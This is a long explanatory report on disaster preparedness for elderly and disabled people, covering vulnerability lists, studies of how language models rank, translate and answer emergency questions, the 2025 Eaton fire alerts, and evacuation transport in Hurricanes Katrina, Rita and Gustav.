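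Officials can phone people listed as possibly needing help to find out who needs it now. When an ice storm threatened New Orleans in January 2014, calls from a city official advised dialysis patients to seek treatment early and told people with breathing machines where to find help if the power failed. A language model with a synthetic voice could make thousands of such calls at once, in several languages, and transfer anyone in difficulty to staff. Speed matters because most portable oxygen concentrators run for only three or four hours on battery at their lowest settings, according to Molinari and colleagues.

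A system that calls residents to ask whether they need help can overlook those who do not answer. Some may already have left, but others may be deaf, have a dead phone or think the call is a scam. Suppose the system calls 2,000 people and 1,400 answer, of whom 100 need help. If one in five of the other 600 needs help, that is another 120 people. A county that saw only the 100 requests on its dashboard would send every team to the smaller group. The system should list unanswered calls as unresolved, and the county should keep some staff free to visit those people at home.

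### Ranking who comes first

If a list has more people than teams can visit at once, someone has to decide the order of visits. An official might ask a language model to rank people by need, using their case notes. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested whether models can produce consistent rankings of this kind. They used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis, and of hospital emergency patients.

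The researchers showed each model two cases at a time, asked which should have priority, and combined the answers into a list, because models are unreliable when asked for a whole ranking at once. A model contradicts itself if it puts Ann before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Ann. The researchers measured this with a coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − T/Tmax, where T is the number of such circles and Tmax is the largest number possible. Among 30 people there can be at most 1,120 circles, so a model that produced 112 would score 0.9. A perfectly consistent model scores 1, and one that chose at random would score about 0 if the group were large.

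They also ran the whole process twice to see whether the two lists agreed. Llama had the lowest rate of contradictions on all four sets of records, but Qwen's lists were the most stable between runs, even though Qwen had the highest rate of contradictions on three of the four sets. Collecting more comparisons made the lists more stable but did not reduce the rate of contradictions. That rate also did not fall as the groups grew, as it should have if the contradictions involved only people with nearly equal needs.

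*Street-Level AI* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, compared models' rankings of homeless households with official vulnerability scores. The rankings differed from the official scores and varied between models and from one run to the next. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores, which were themselves poor predictors.

These results apply only partly to disasters. The three models in the 2026 study had seven or eight billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading models, which may be much more consistent. The researchers chose models they could run on their own computers because the records were sensitive, and a county with medical data might do the same. Homelessness services also weigh long-term needs that reasonable people rank differently. During a power cut, planners can often decide whom to help first from a few facts, such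 as whether someone can breathe without a machine and how long its battery will last. A written rule based on those facts gives the same answer every time, and a resident can challenge it.

The test itself is easier to apply elsewhere. Before relying on any model, a county could have it compare 30 realistic cases in pairs, which takes 435 comparisons, and count how often its rankings go in a circle. But a model that always put English speakers first would still pass. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect consistent bias, so a subgroup test is also necessary. If a county has no time for either test, it would be safer to have a language model extract the relevant facts from case notes, have a person check them, and use the rule to set the order.

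### Privacy and the cost of not being found

People who gave Medicare their details to get their treatment paid for did not expect a police officer to come to the door and ask about their oxygen machine. The government published a notice of the new use in the Federal Register, its official journal, but one of its own lawyers said only that this put patients on notice "at least theoretically". Christy Dunaway, who worked on emergency planning for the National Council on Independent Living, called the practice invasive. She and others feared that officials might force disabled people into shelters that could not accommodate them.

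The case for privacy is stronger when AI links the records, because one file could then show who is disabled, lives alone and rarely goes out. That file would be useful to a burglar or to an agency looking for someone. In some American cities, emergency medical services have already searched their records for people who make repeated, costly ambulance trips, and have sometimes passed the names to the police. A family that fears deportation or losing a benefit may respond by avoiding clinics altogether. That harm would occur every day, while the list might save a life once in ten years.

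Too much caution about privacy can also harm people, such as someone whose medical device runs out of battery in four hours. If officials in New Orleans had been allowed to look only for people who had enrolled, they would not have known about 596 of the 611 people they needed to find. Most of the residents they visited were glad to see them, even though news of the National Security Agency's mass surveillance had broken only five days earlier. Molinari and colleagues note that health care providers hesitate to work with public officials for fear of breaking privacy law, although the law makes exceptions for public health. Federal officials also decided, at least at first, not to identify people with mental illnesses or intellectual disabilities, to protect them from stigma. This could leave out someone who does not understand an evacuation order. In Japan, by contrast, more than nine in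 ten municipalities include people with these disabilities on their lists.

Japan tries to satisfy both sides by setting different rules for listing people and for sharing their details. Municipalities can list people without consent, but they need consent to give those details to helpers before a disaster, unless a local ordinance allows sharing without it. Once disaster strikes, they can share without consent, but by then a helper who has never met the person or tried the route may have only minutes. Municipalities share details in advance for 39.9% of people on the lists, down slightly from 40.3% in the 2024 survey. The rest can include people who refused, people who never replied, and everyone in the 99 municipalities that share nothing in advance.

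Changing the law might not solve this. In Hyogo Prefecture, 14 of 41 municipalities have special ordinances on sharing, the highest proportion in Japan, yet the prefecture shares the details of only 23.7% of the people listed. Kagawa has no such ordinances and shares 86.2%. Hyogo lists a much larger part of its population, which may explain some of the difference, but Kagawa's figure suggests municipalities can obtain consent on a large scale if they ask.

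On balance, using claims data without prior consent seems justified for people who could die within hours of losing power, because registries miss most of them and the search reveals little beyond their address and the machine they depend on. The law should then bar police, immigration and benefits agencies from using the list, and the health department should send nurses or volunteers to people's homes. According to ASTHO, the federal programme already gives names only to authorised health officials for life-saving outreach. Individual evacuation plans should remain voluntary, since nobody can write a useful one without the person's cooperation.

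Neither method is likely to find people who have no insurance and avoid officials. A church or community group they trust could agree to check on its members and give rescuers an address only when someone asks for help, so the county would never need to keep their names.

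## Preparing warnings that everyone can receive and understand

Most residents will learn about a fire or flood from a public warning, whether or not their names are on a county's list. An official has to decide to send the warning and choose a channel, such as a phone alert or siren. Residents then have to receive it, understand it and be able to act on it.

Losses at these stages multiply. Suppose half the people in a zone receive a warning, which is realistic because only about half of Butte County's calls connected during the Camp Fire. If 90% of those people understand the warning, and 90% of those who understand it can act on it, it works for 41% of the zone. If only 30% of the residents with limited English who receive it understand it, it works for 14% of that group. A perfect translation would raise that share to 45%, but most of the group would still be at home.

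### Deciding to send: the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire started near Altadena, in Los Angeles County, on the evening of 7 January 2025 and killed 19 people. Inside Climate News reports that 16 of them were elderly or disabled or had limited mobility, and that 18 lived west of Lake Avenue. The area west of Lake Avenue received its first alert more than eight hours after the county first warned other zones. The times below come mainly from extracts of a consultants' review that LA County has published.

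| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all aircraft |
| 6:48 p.m. | The first alert tells 12 zones, including Altadena east of Lake Avenue, to monitor the fire |
| 7:26 p.m. | Commanders request the first evacuation orders |
| 10:50 p.m. | Emergency callers report fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Firefighters radio that the fire appears to be moving west |
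| About 3:00 a.m. | Commanders request alerts for areas west of Lake Avenue |
| 3:25 a.m. | The county sends those alerts |
| About 5:15 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

A building west of Lake Avenue was on fire two and a half hours before the alert went out, and the radio report came 67 minutes before the alert. Commanders took about 42 of those 67 minutes to decide, and staff took the other 25 to pass the decision on and send the alert.

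Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) describes how this relay worked. Fire and sheriff's officials chose the area and told a county Office of Emergency Management employee at the command post, who phoned or texted a colleague in the emergency operations centre. That colleague entered the area into the alerting software. This took 20 to 30 minutes, down from 30 to 60 under an older system. The county had signed a contract for new software only that November, and four staff members had trained on it. An experienced colleague was out of town at a training event.

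#### What the reviews concluded

Los Angeles County supervisors commissioned McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) to identify lessons, not to judge who was at fault. The consulting firm first published it in September 2025 and amended it the following May. According to the county's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*, the consultants blamed outdated policies, inconsistent practices and weak communications rather than a "single point of failure". They recommended clearer rules on who decides to evacuate an area, and a larger emergency management staff.

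A second firm, Citygate Associates, examined officials' decisions between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. and found "no failure" to order evacuations west of Lake Avenue in time, as LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials* reported in May 2026. Without aircraft, commanders could not see where the fire was going, and they had concentrated their crews on its eastern side, where it first spread. Citygate thought downed power lines had probably caused the fires reported in the west before 1 a.m. It also concluded that race, age and wealth played no part in the decisions. Planners had used Lake Avenue as a boundary between evacuation zones because it was a long, obvious street.

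The two firms also looked into a disputed phone call. Firefighters in Altadena remembered suggesting, shortly before midnight, that the county evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada. Commanders did not remember this. Citygate then found text messages that led McChrystal Group to amend its account but not its findings. The call took place at 11:23 p.m. Texts at 11:30 and 11:32 named two zones for evacuation "all along the foothill", both already under evacuation orders, and did not mention Altadena or La Cañada. The texts weaken the firefighters' account but do not disprove it, because they may leave out part of the conversation.

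#### The case against "no failure"

Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that the Citygate report felt like another "slap in the face" because it again blamed the extreme conditions. The county fire department had commissioned the report, so Citygate was judging its own client's decisions. The Associated Press interviewed survivors, analysed the available data and found that evacuation orders for some Altadena neighbourhoods came long after houses there had burned.

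That finding is consistent with the official timeline. Wind carried embers ahead of the main front, so houses could burn hours before the front arrived. Both reviews emphasise that the alert came before the front, but that was little help to someone whose roof caught fire at 1 a.m.

The front's arrival is also a poor benchmark for people who need time to leave. In California, an evacuation warning is an alert level below an evacuation order, and people who need extra time are supposed to leave as soon as it is issued. The areas west of Lake Avenue did not receive one before 3:25 a.m., 110 minutes before the front crossed the street. That is enough time for most people with a car, but someone who needed two hours to arrange a lift and pack medical equipment would still have been at home when the front crossed.

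Citygate could therefore be right that commanders ordered the evacuation as soon as they had good evidence, and the county could still have been wrong not to send a warning earlier. The evidence before 1 a.m. was mixed. Callers had reported fire in the west and the winds were changeable, but the official damage records list none of the addresses in the early calls. A needless warning would have woken some residents and might have made them less likely to heed the next one. With the aircraft grounded and the fire's direction so uncertain, an earlier warning still seems justified, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

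The deaths west of Lake Avenue don't settle the question, because the fire moved faster and burned more intensely there than it had earlier, and more people might have died even with the same notice. The absence of bias in the decisions also doesn't show that the system served older and disabled residents adequately. In the New York case, the judge found no intent to discriminate but still held the city liable. The governor's office and the state auditor are reviewing the fires, and California's attorney general is investigating the county's response.

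AI could help with only part of this delay. Software that let commanders mark an area on a map and send the alert themselves might save most of the 25-minute relay, but it would not need AI. An AI tool could have grouped the emergency calls from the west and pointed out a cluster to commanders, but given the damage records, it might equally have raised a false alarm. It would be more useful for prompting an early warning than for triggering an order.

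### Choosing a channel that reaches people

Wireless Emergency Alerts, a federal system, could have reached every mobile phone in Butte's and Sonoma's evacuation zones. Its messages have a distinctive sound and vibration, and network congestion does not affect them. Both counties relied instead on opt-in alerts, which look like ordinary texts or calls and can be blocked by congestion. The California State Auditor found that, even after the 2017 fires, the number of phone numbers on Sonoma's opt-in system was less than 60% of the county's population. Many of Los Angeles County's alerts still required residents to opt in when the Eaton fire began.

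Sonoma had some reason to be reluctant to use the federal system. Harris County, Texas, had complained in July 2017 that the alerts could not target an area accurately. When Sonoma tested the system in September 2018, alerts went well beyond the intended area, and phone companies delivered them inconsistently. But alerting some people unnecessarily is usually better than missing people in danger.

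The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, now requires phone companies to send alerts to the whole target area and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it (*Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems*, 2026). The rule has exceptions for older phones and networks, and for phones with location services turned off.

People can also miss an alert because of their mobile carrier. In 2021, AT&T told the FCC that it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon repeated them once, after a minute. A Verizon customer whose phone was off for five minutes could have missed a warning that a neighbour with AT&T received. In June 2026, the FCC proposed that carriers keep sending an alert, until the emergency ends, to phones that enter the area. It also asked whether alerts should display a symbol for the type of emergency, which could help people who read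 little English or cannot read.

Phone alerts are little use where the network or the power has failed, as both did in parts of Los Angeles County that night. Some of the county's alerts also required people to open a link for the full information, which takes a data connection and some confidence with a phone. McChrystal Group thought older residents who were not monitoring alerts were at greater risk of leaving late. Officers going door to door could have reached some of them, but the sheriff's department was short of vehicles.

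Other warning channels exclude different people. Carole Lazorisak, who has been deaf since birth, did not hear the police megaphones in her Staten Island neighbourhood before Hurricane Sandy. The sea tore her house off its foundation. At the relief centre, she found no signs for deaf people and nothing directing her to an interpreter. Her story appears in the National Council on Disability's *Effective Communications for People with Disabilities* (2014), which also lists televised announcements without sign language interpreters, maps that disabled people cannot use, and websites that do not work with blind people's screen-reading software. The council found that warnings in several forms reach more disabled people, so a county needs to use sound, text, pictures and signing together.

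### Understanding the message

Ventura County sent its evacuation messages only in English. A community organisation told the auditor that some parents relied on their children to translate, which made it hard for them to judge the danger. The county said it had never received feedback that it needed alerts in other languages. Sonoma County also sent messages only in English. It said its emergency coordinator was out of town when the fires began and sent the warnings remotely, without access to translators. The auditor doubted this explanation because the county sent nothing in another language for the rest of the fire.

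A language model on the coordinator's laptop could have overcome the obstacle that Sonoma described. It would have helped Ventura less, because officials there apparently had not realised that they needed to translate anything. Translation also cannot fix a poorly written warning. Sonoma sometimes told people to evacuate without mentioning a fire, and an accurate Spanish translation would have omitted the fire too.

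#### Fixed templates

The FCC has chosen to have people translate standard messages in advance. Its order, adopted in January 2025 and summarised in the Federal Register (2025), covers 18 types of alert, including fires, tsunamis and flash floods. Each has a version in English, 13 other languages and American Sign Language. The federal system had previously supported only English and Spanish, according to Slator's *Over a Dozen Attorneys General Call on FCC*.

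An official will choose a template and fill in up to four blanks: the agency's name, the place, the time the danger should end, and a web address. The phone will then show the template in the language its owner has selected, followed by the English version. An older phone may show only the English. The sign language versions are fixed videos without these details, so a deaf user will have to read the place and time in the English text.

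The templates show that a good translation takes a lot of work, even for professionals. The FCC hired a translation service and invited native speakers to comment. Commenters suggested changes in seven languages, and the FCC corrected errors and awkward phrases. Nobody commented on the Arabic, Italian or Portuguese drafts. The FCC also simplified the English, replacing "flying debris" with "flying objects" and changing a warning not to go out into the calm of a hurricane's eye to "Do NOT go outside if the wind calms!"

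The templates have a serious limitation for evacuations. The FCC rejected a general evacuation template because people are less likely to act when a message does not explain the danger. A county evacuating because of a failing dam would have to use the flood template or write its own message. The fire template does tell people to evacuate, but the City of Berkeley objected that this does not fit California's evacuation warnings, which tell most people only to prepare. The FCC replied that these warnings already tell some people to leave. They do, but a county that used the template for a warning would tell everyone to leave, including people it would rather keep off the roads until those who need more time have left.

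The choice of languages leaves out some communities too. The 13 languages are the most widely spoken in the country after English, but their speakers are not always the people who most need a translation. They include German and Italian but not Mixtec or Hmong, which is one of the two main languages other than English in Butte County. The Weather Service suggested adding languages that are important in particular states and territories, such as Samoan, Chamorro and Ilocano. The FCC declined because it had no clear rule for deciding which others to add.

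The order also took 11 months to appear in the Federal Register, and more than a dozen state attorneys general pressed the FCC about the delay. Phone companies have 30 months from publication to comply, so the deadline is now 12 June 2028, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026). Local officials do not have to use the templates even then. But they can already put the texts on their web pages and send out the sign language videos, according to the Pacific ADA Center's *FCC emergency alert message templates in 14 spoken languages* (2025), so a county has no reason to wait until 2028 to adapt them.

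#### AI translation at the National Weather Service

The National Weather Service translates whole forecasts and warnings with AI. Its bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour translating a single message by hand, according to the Illinois News Bureau, which is too long for a tornado warning. In late 2023 the agency replaced this work with software from the company Lilt, which adapts language models to weather terms. A forecaster issues the English text, and the software produces the other versions almost immediately. The agency posts them on a website it describes as experimental and broadcasts some over its radio stations.

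In early April 2025 the contract lapsed and the translations stopped. O'Malley (2025), in *National Weather Service no longer translating products*, reported that the agency declined to say more. Grist found that many warnings went out only in English that month, during flash floods in Louisiana, deadly hail in Oklahoma and Texas, and tornadoes in nine states. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt because of this. On 24 April the agency announced that it had reinstated the contract (Eos, 2025), which Grist later learned was renewed for a year. Staff were still restoring parts of the service in May.

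The service continued after that renewal ended, and in June it was offered in languages including Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Samoan and French, according to an article for the University of Illinois (Yoksoulian, 2026). Its legal basis has weakened, though. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and withdrew an earlier order that had required federally funded bodies to help people with limited English. Agencies may still translate warnings, but that order no longer requires them to. New York and Hawaii are unusual in having their own laws that require emergency translation.

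A contract failure caused the interruption, which would have had the same effect however accurate the software was. A county that relies on one company's translator should keep a set of translated messages on its own computers and know which staff or volunteers can translate if the service stops. The Weather Service can warn residents in other languages that a flood is coming, but its translations do not cover the sheriff's instructions about which streets to leave, so the county still has to translate those itself.

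#### What machine translation can get wrong

Place names in evacuation orders are particularly difficult to translate because residents have to match them to road signs. If software turned Lake Avenue into "Avenida del Lago", a Spanish reader would look for a street that does not exist. The FCC leaves place names in its templates untranslated, partly because translating them could cause confusion in languages with a different word order or written from right to left. But someone who reads only Arabic script may not recognise an English street name in an Arabic sentence.

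Translation software must also preserve a message's exact instructions. Losing the "not" from "do not go outside" would reverse the instruction. An overly literal translation of "shelter in place" could seem to direct people to a public shelter when they should stay at home. The translation must also distinguish an order to leave now from advice to get ready.

Warnings could lose their urgency in translation even before AI tools were used. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, many of whom spoke only Spanish. The local Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the official warning. The Illinois News Bureau attributes the warning's failure to a literal translation, because the English term "warning" had no Spanish equivalent. In American forecasts, the term means that the danger is imminent, which an ordinary word for caution does not convey.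 The tornado was so violent that a better translation might not have saved everyone.

Sign language is even harder to translate automatically. American Sign Language has its own grammar and uses facial expressions to convey meaning, including urgency. Even the FCC's first sign language templates drew complaints about excessive fingerspelling, English word order and facial expressions that did not match the danger. The final videos use a certified deaf interpreter. An animated signer that replaced English words one at a time would probably have the same faults as the first templates.

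These examples show what to check for, but not how often current models make such mistakes. A strong model may well avoid all of them in Spanish. To find out how well the model handles Hmong, a county needs Hmong speakers to read its actual evacuation messages.

Fixed templates make that checking manageable. The FCC's 18 alerts required 252 written translations, counting both Chinese scripts, which people could review once and then reuse. A model that translates each new message live can cover far more situations and languages, but nobody has time to check its output during a fire. Counties can combine the two approaches by having a model draft translations of their own templates in languages that the FCC omitted, which local speakers could correct before the fire season. During the emergency, staff would then need live translation only for details such as a newly closed road, and should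 send the English alongside it.

### Texting 911 in another language

People who receive a warning but cannot leave without help may need to contact 911, the American emergency number. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a product that translates text messages sent to 911. In September 2025, they visited the 911 centre of an Ohio city of 900,000 people. The centre had accepted texts in English since 2019, mainly for deaf people and callers who could not safely speak. By the time of the visit, its software supplier was advertising automatic translation in 55 languages.

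Two of the researchers' colleagues, who work with immigrant victims of crime, tested the system in their own languages with phrases from real text messages, and both had trouble with it. The Arabic translation was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but people mostly text in regional dialects, whose words and spellings the system handled poorly.

The system recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The tester was unsure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the symbols he needed. Messages in non-Latin scripts also worked only on AT&T's network, so Nepali speakers with other phone companies had no reliable way to use the service, even though Nepali was listed as supported.

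The person texting would not have known what had gone wrong. The dispatcher saw the original message and the translation, but usually could not read the original. The texter saw neither the translation nor the language the software had detected, and was not told that a machine was translating. Court and colleagues recommend showing the original and the translation to both sides, because many texters know enough English to notice a serious mistake. They acknowledge that long disclaimers could slow an emergency conversation, and say this should be tested.

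The supplier had given the centre's staff no accuracy figures, and no human translators checked the messages, even afterwards. The supplier said the product was meant to shorten response times, but nobody was measuring whether it did. The list of 55 languages, which the researchers could get only by asking the centre, left out some of the county's most common ones.

The city already had human interpreters for voice calls, and used them for about 4,000 of 670,000 calls (0.6%) in 2024. In the area, 6.4% of residents over five have limited English. Some callers may have managed in English or asked a relative to speak, but people may also not know about the interpreters. A local news report made this worse by suggesting that people could text instead of relying on an interpreter. The centre's staff prefer voice calls because they can hear distress and background noise.

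The study covers one centre and two testers, and it gives no error rates. The researchers could not confirm which model the product used, but the supplier advertised Microsoft's translation service. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026, which may handle dialects and Latin-script Nepali much better. A better model would not fix the failures of procurement and disclosure. Court and colleagues are also right that the product should be compared with the human interpreters the law already requires, rather than with no translation at all. But an imperfect text translation may be the only option for someone who is hiding from an attacker and cannot speak.

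### Asking a chatbot by text or by voice

Alerts are short, and residents often have questions about their own situation. A public chatbot could answer them, and one that accepts speech could help people who are blind, have trouble typing or do not read well. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance*, Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit (2026) tested whether models answer spoken and written questions with the same advice.

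Researchers wrote 40 scenarios from real emergency alerts. For each, they asked what a pregnant woman, a mother with a toddler, a hard-of-hearing person and an older person with dementia should do to stay safe. They put these 160 questions to three openly available AI models, once as text and once as a recording, and compared the answers.

Some answers differed sharply between written and spoken questions. When the person with dementia asked about a dust advisory in writing, the model Audio Flamingo advised staying indoors, closing the windows, using an air filter and wearing a mask outside. Its reply to the spoken question was that "the elderly individual" should follow safety protocols and perhaps consult a healthcare provider. The wording suggests that the model was describing the recording instead of answering the speaker. Developers might be able to correct this with better instructions.

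The researchers calculated a factual overlap score, F = 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of key terms in the answer to the spoken question that also appear in the answer to the written question, and R measures how much of the wording matches. A score of 1 means a complete match.

| Person asking | Audio Flamingo | SALMONN | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mother with toddler | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
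| Older person with dementia | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Hard-of-hearing person | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Overall | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Qwen's overlap score of 0.43 partly reflects its choice of words, so it is not the percentage of facts preserved. Its average wording match was 0.34, which would have limited the score to about 0.51 even if every key term had matched. On a separate measure of similar meaning, Qwen scored 0.90. Harmless rewording therefore lowers the overlap score. The score can also miss dangerous omissions, because an answer that says only "stay indoors" gets full marks for P if the longer written answer also includes that instruction.

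The hard-of-hearing person had the lowest scores on two models. The paper describes this person as SALMONN's best case, but her score there ranks third of four. Gupta and colleagues did not ask the same questions without mentioning a disability or other need, so the differences may have nothing to do with who was asking. They also used only one speaker's voice and ran no significance tests, and they describe the findings as indicative. The study does show that a chatbot can do well on typed questions and fail on spoken ones. A county should test both, with older speakers and different accents, and have people check whether each answer contains the necessary advice.

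A chatbot that answers consistently can still be out of date. Someone west of Lake Avenue who asked at 2 a.m. whether to evacuate would have learned, correctly, that the county had issued no order for the area. Many people would have found that reassuring, and posts claiming that the fire was moving east had already made some residents reluctant to leave. A safer answer would give the time of the latest official information, mention any nearby orders, and advise anyone who needs extra time to leave without waiting for an order.

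### Being able to act

Kate Alexandria, who lived on Lake Avenue, has an autoimmune disorder and does not drive. She escaped the Eaton fire because a friend picked her up. She told Inside Climate News that she could not have evacuated alone even with a warning. To be useful to her, a warning would have needed to include who could drive her and how to reach them.

The FCC's templates have no blank for a phone number. An association of emergency call centres asked for one in the template for 911 outages, but the FCC refused because officials can include a web address. A Vietnamese speaker without a car could therefore receive a clear instruction to evacuate in her own language but have to open a web page in English to find out where to catch the bus. Counties that have arranged buses can avoid this by translating the page in advance and adding the pick-up points and a staffed phone number.

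## Arranging transport and shelter

Officials had planned to evacuate New Orleans residents without transport by bus, but when Hurricane Katrina approached in August 2005, nobody had secured the drivers or chosen a destination. In 2000, 27.3% of the city's 188,251 households, or about 51,000, had no vehicle, compared with 10.3% nationally, according to The Data Center's *Orleans Parish*, a summary of census results. City officials acknowledged in their emergency plan that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own and promised "special arrangements" for them. The regional plan, described in *Lessons From Katrina*, called for school and municipal buses to carry them.

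### Katrina: buses without drivers or a destination

*Pre-Storm Evacuations*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes how New Orleans failed to complete its evacuation transport agreements. In late 2004 the city's health director, Kevin Stephens, drafted agreements with the railway company Amtrak, the transit authority, the school board and two other cities. Only Amtrak saw its draft. Talks stalled over a shortage of drivers and of shelter places outside the city. In June 2005 Terry Ebbert, the city's homeland security director, stopped the talks because hurricane season had begun, explaining, "You can't go to war still drafting your plan." The committee disagreed, since the city had held a transport workshop that July.

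Louisiana's transportation department signed a state plan that made it responsible for finding evacuation buses. Its secretary, Johnny Bradberry, later admitted that the department had done nothing to find any. He had signed to avoid delaying the plan, although he did not think his department should have the job. The state's emergency office never checked whether the department was doing it.

The transit authority owned 372 buses and employed 650 drivers. It estimated that a bus could carry 40 people with their luggage, so the full fleet could have moved almost 15,000 people at a time. But only about 100 drivers volunteered, enough to move 4,000 at a time. To move 100,000 people, each driver would have had to make 25 trips, and the nearest safe place was at least 45 miles away. Joseph Matthews, the city's emergency director, had told state and federal officials about the shortage in July,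 though he did not formally ask for help, and they recruited no drivers.

The city did not even fully use the drivers it had. On the weekend before the storm, Matthews turned down the transit authority's offers of help because he had no shelters to send the buses to. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report on Katrina, police and firefighters asked people to go to checkpoints, where buses picked them up and took them only as far as the Superdome, a stadium in the city.

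People with cars fared much better. Louisiana had revised its traffic plan after Hurricane Ivan in 2004, when some drivers sat in jams for 12 to 15 hours. For Katrina, it used both sides of the main highways for outbound traffic and evacuated about a million people, with delays of two to three hours at most. The state and its parishes could evidently plan an evacuation well after an earlier attempt had failed and they had agreed in writing on who would do what.

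#### After the levees broke

Officials knew that buses from other parts of the country would take at least 72 hours to arrive, but nobody ordered them before the storm. Katrina struck on Monday, 29 August, and the governor asked FEMA for 500 buses that day. *Post-Landfall Evacuation*, another chapter of the Senate report, records that FEMA cut the request to 455 and passed it to the federal transportation department at 1:45 a.m. on Wednesday. The first buses reached a staging area outside the city about five hours later, but buses did not reach the Superdome in large numbers until Thursday. By then 20,000 to 30,000 people were waiting there.

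As many as 200 of the transit authority's buses were on high ground at a wharf inside the city, and the road to them was open. The authority never told city officials where the buses were, and the officials believed they had flooded. No drivers reached the wharf until Thursday. A shared list of vehicles and their locations would have been enough to find them. Someone would have had to be responsible for keeping the list current, but it would not have needed AI.

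#### Who died

*Hurricane Katrina Deaths, Louisiana, 2005*, by Brunkard, Namulanda and Ratard, identified 971 deaths in the state from death certificates and a federal mortuary team's records. Of those who died, 40% drowned and 49% were 75 or older. In New Orleans, Black adults died at 1.7 to 4 times the rate of white adults, depending on age. In an earlier state count, reported in the Jackson Free Press article *Study Most Katrina Victims Elderly*, more than 215 of 1,048 bodies were found in or around hospitals and nursing homes. At least one nursing home tried to leave but could not find bus drivers by the time the mayor ordered an evacuation, 19 hours before the storm was expected.

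Death certificates don't show whether someone owned a car, so nobody can say how many of the dead would have left on a bus. Ebbert maintained that most of those who stayed had chosen to, and some surely had. Older residents had sat out earlier hurricanes, and the House report assigns part of the blame to people who could have left. It also notes that the storm came at the end of the month, when some had no money for petrol. The Senate committee pointed out that 10,000 to 15,000 people went to the Superdome before the storm, which suggests that many would have accepted a ride out of the city. More than 70,000 people stayed, and because the city offered them no way out, nobody can know who would have refused one.

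Benilda Caixeta, who used a wheelchair, tried for days to leave. She repeatedly booked the city's paratransit, a door-to-door service for disabled people, but it never came. She was on the phone to a disability advocate when water entered her home, and she was found dead beside her wheelchair five days later. Kailes (2025) tells her story in *Transit Evacuation Plans for People with Disabilities* and says that disabled people often cannot rely on paratransit even in good weather. Planners who depend on a service in an emergency should at least check how well it performs on ordinary days.

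### Rita: the danger of the journey

Three weeks after Katrina, officials ordered 1.8 million people in Texas to evacuate before Hurricane Rita, according to the Federal Highway Administration. On 23 September a coach carrying 44 residents and staff from a care home near Houston caught fire outside Dallas, and 23 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the fire to a wheel bearing that had overheated for lack of lubrication. It also found that the accident was deadlier because many passengers had limited ability to get out by themselves.

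Unlike New Orleans, the home had found its residents a bus and a driver. But the bus was unsafe, and residents who had needed help boarding also needed help to escape. During the Hurricane Ivan evacuation a year earlier, nursing home residents had died on the road in heat and traffic. For very frail people, a long journey may be more dangerous than staying in a strong building with a generator. Planners need to compare these risks for each facility well before a storm, because homes that wait until they are certain will have to look for drivers when everyone else does.

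### Gustav: the reform in use

After Katrina, New Orleans developed a plan it called city-assisted evacuation. Residents who could not leave by themselves registered through the city's telephone line. City buses would take them from 17 pick-up points to a central site, and the state would then move them to shelters elsewhere.

Hurricane Gustav tested the plan in 2008. Pacific Standard's *Mass Evacuation Worked in Rehearsal, But …* reports that the buses began their rounds three days before the storm struck, and describes such a detailed plan for people without cars as extremely rare. About two million people left coastal Louisiana, most in their own vehicles. Jerry Sneed, the city's emergency director, attributed the success mainly to residents who had listened to officials (Claims Journal, 2008).

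The best evidence on how passengers fared is a telephone survey of people who had registered. For the *City-Assisted Evacuation Plan Participant Survey Report*, Kiefer, Jenkins and Laska (2009) drew a random sample from a list of more than 18,000 people in 7,000 families. Almost three-quarters of participants were satisfied, 15% were not, and more than three-quarters said they would use the service again. Almost half had no vehicle, and another quarter either could not afford to leave or did not trust their car to get them out.

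Many who registered left some other way, usually with relatives. The survey report puts the share who used the city's service at 41%, but it also counts 364 completed surveys and 340 people who left by other means, which would make the share 52%. At either rate, a county that sent a seat for every person registered would send about twice as many as it needed. Planning for only half would still be risky, because relatives may be away next time.

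The survey left out people who did not evacuate, so it cannot show whom the service failed to reach. People who used the service complained most often about the bus drivers. One man's journey took 18 hours, partly because the driver fell asleep and went into a ditch. Some residents had not realised that the transport was free, which could have kept others from using it.

The driver shortage recurred in Terrebonne Parish, on the coast. The parish had 100 buses, and the state sent 25 more without drivers. Houma Times reported that moving 2,500 people took nearly a full day instead of three to four hours. About 500 of them slept on the floor of a civic centre until 79 National Guard members arrived to drive.

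#### Slow exercises and a fast storm

New Orleans did not need the plan again for years, so it practised the plan in exercises. Schrilla (2019), in *Evacuation and Return*, reports that the rehearsed process would probably have been too slow for a real storm. Staff had to register and track every evacuee while dealing with a wide range of medical needs, and the queue backed up. Many residents still had not heard of the service. The 17 pick-up points no longer matched the neighbourhoods where the most vulnerable people lived, so some residents would have had a long walk. The city has since looked for a larger site and quicker ways to move people with medical needs.

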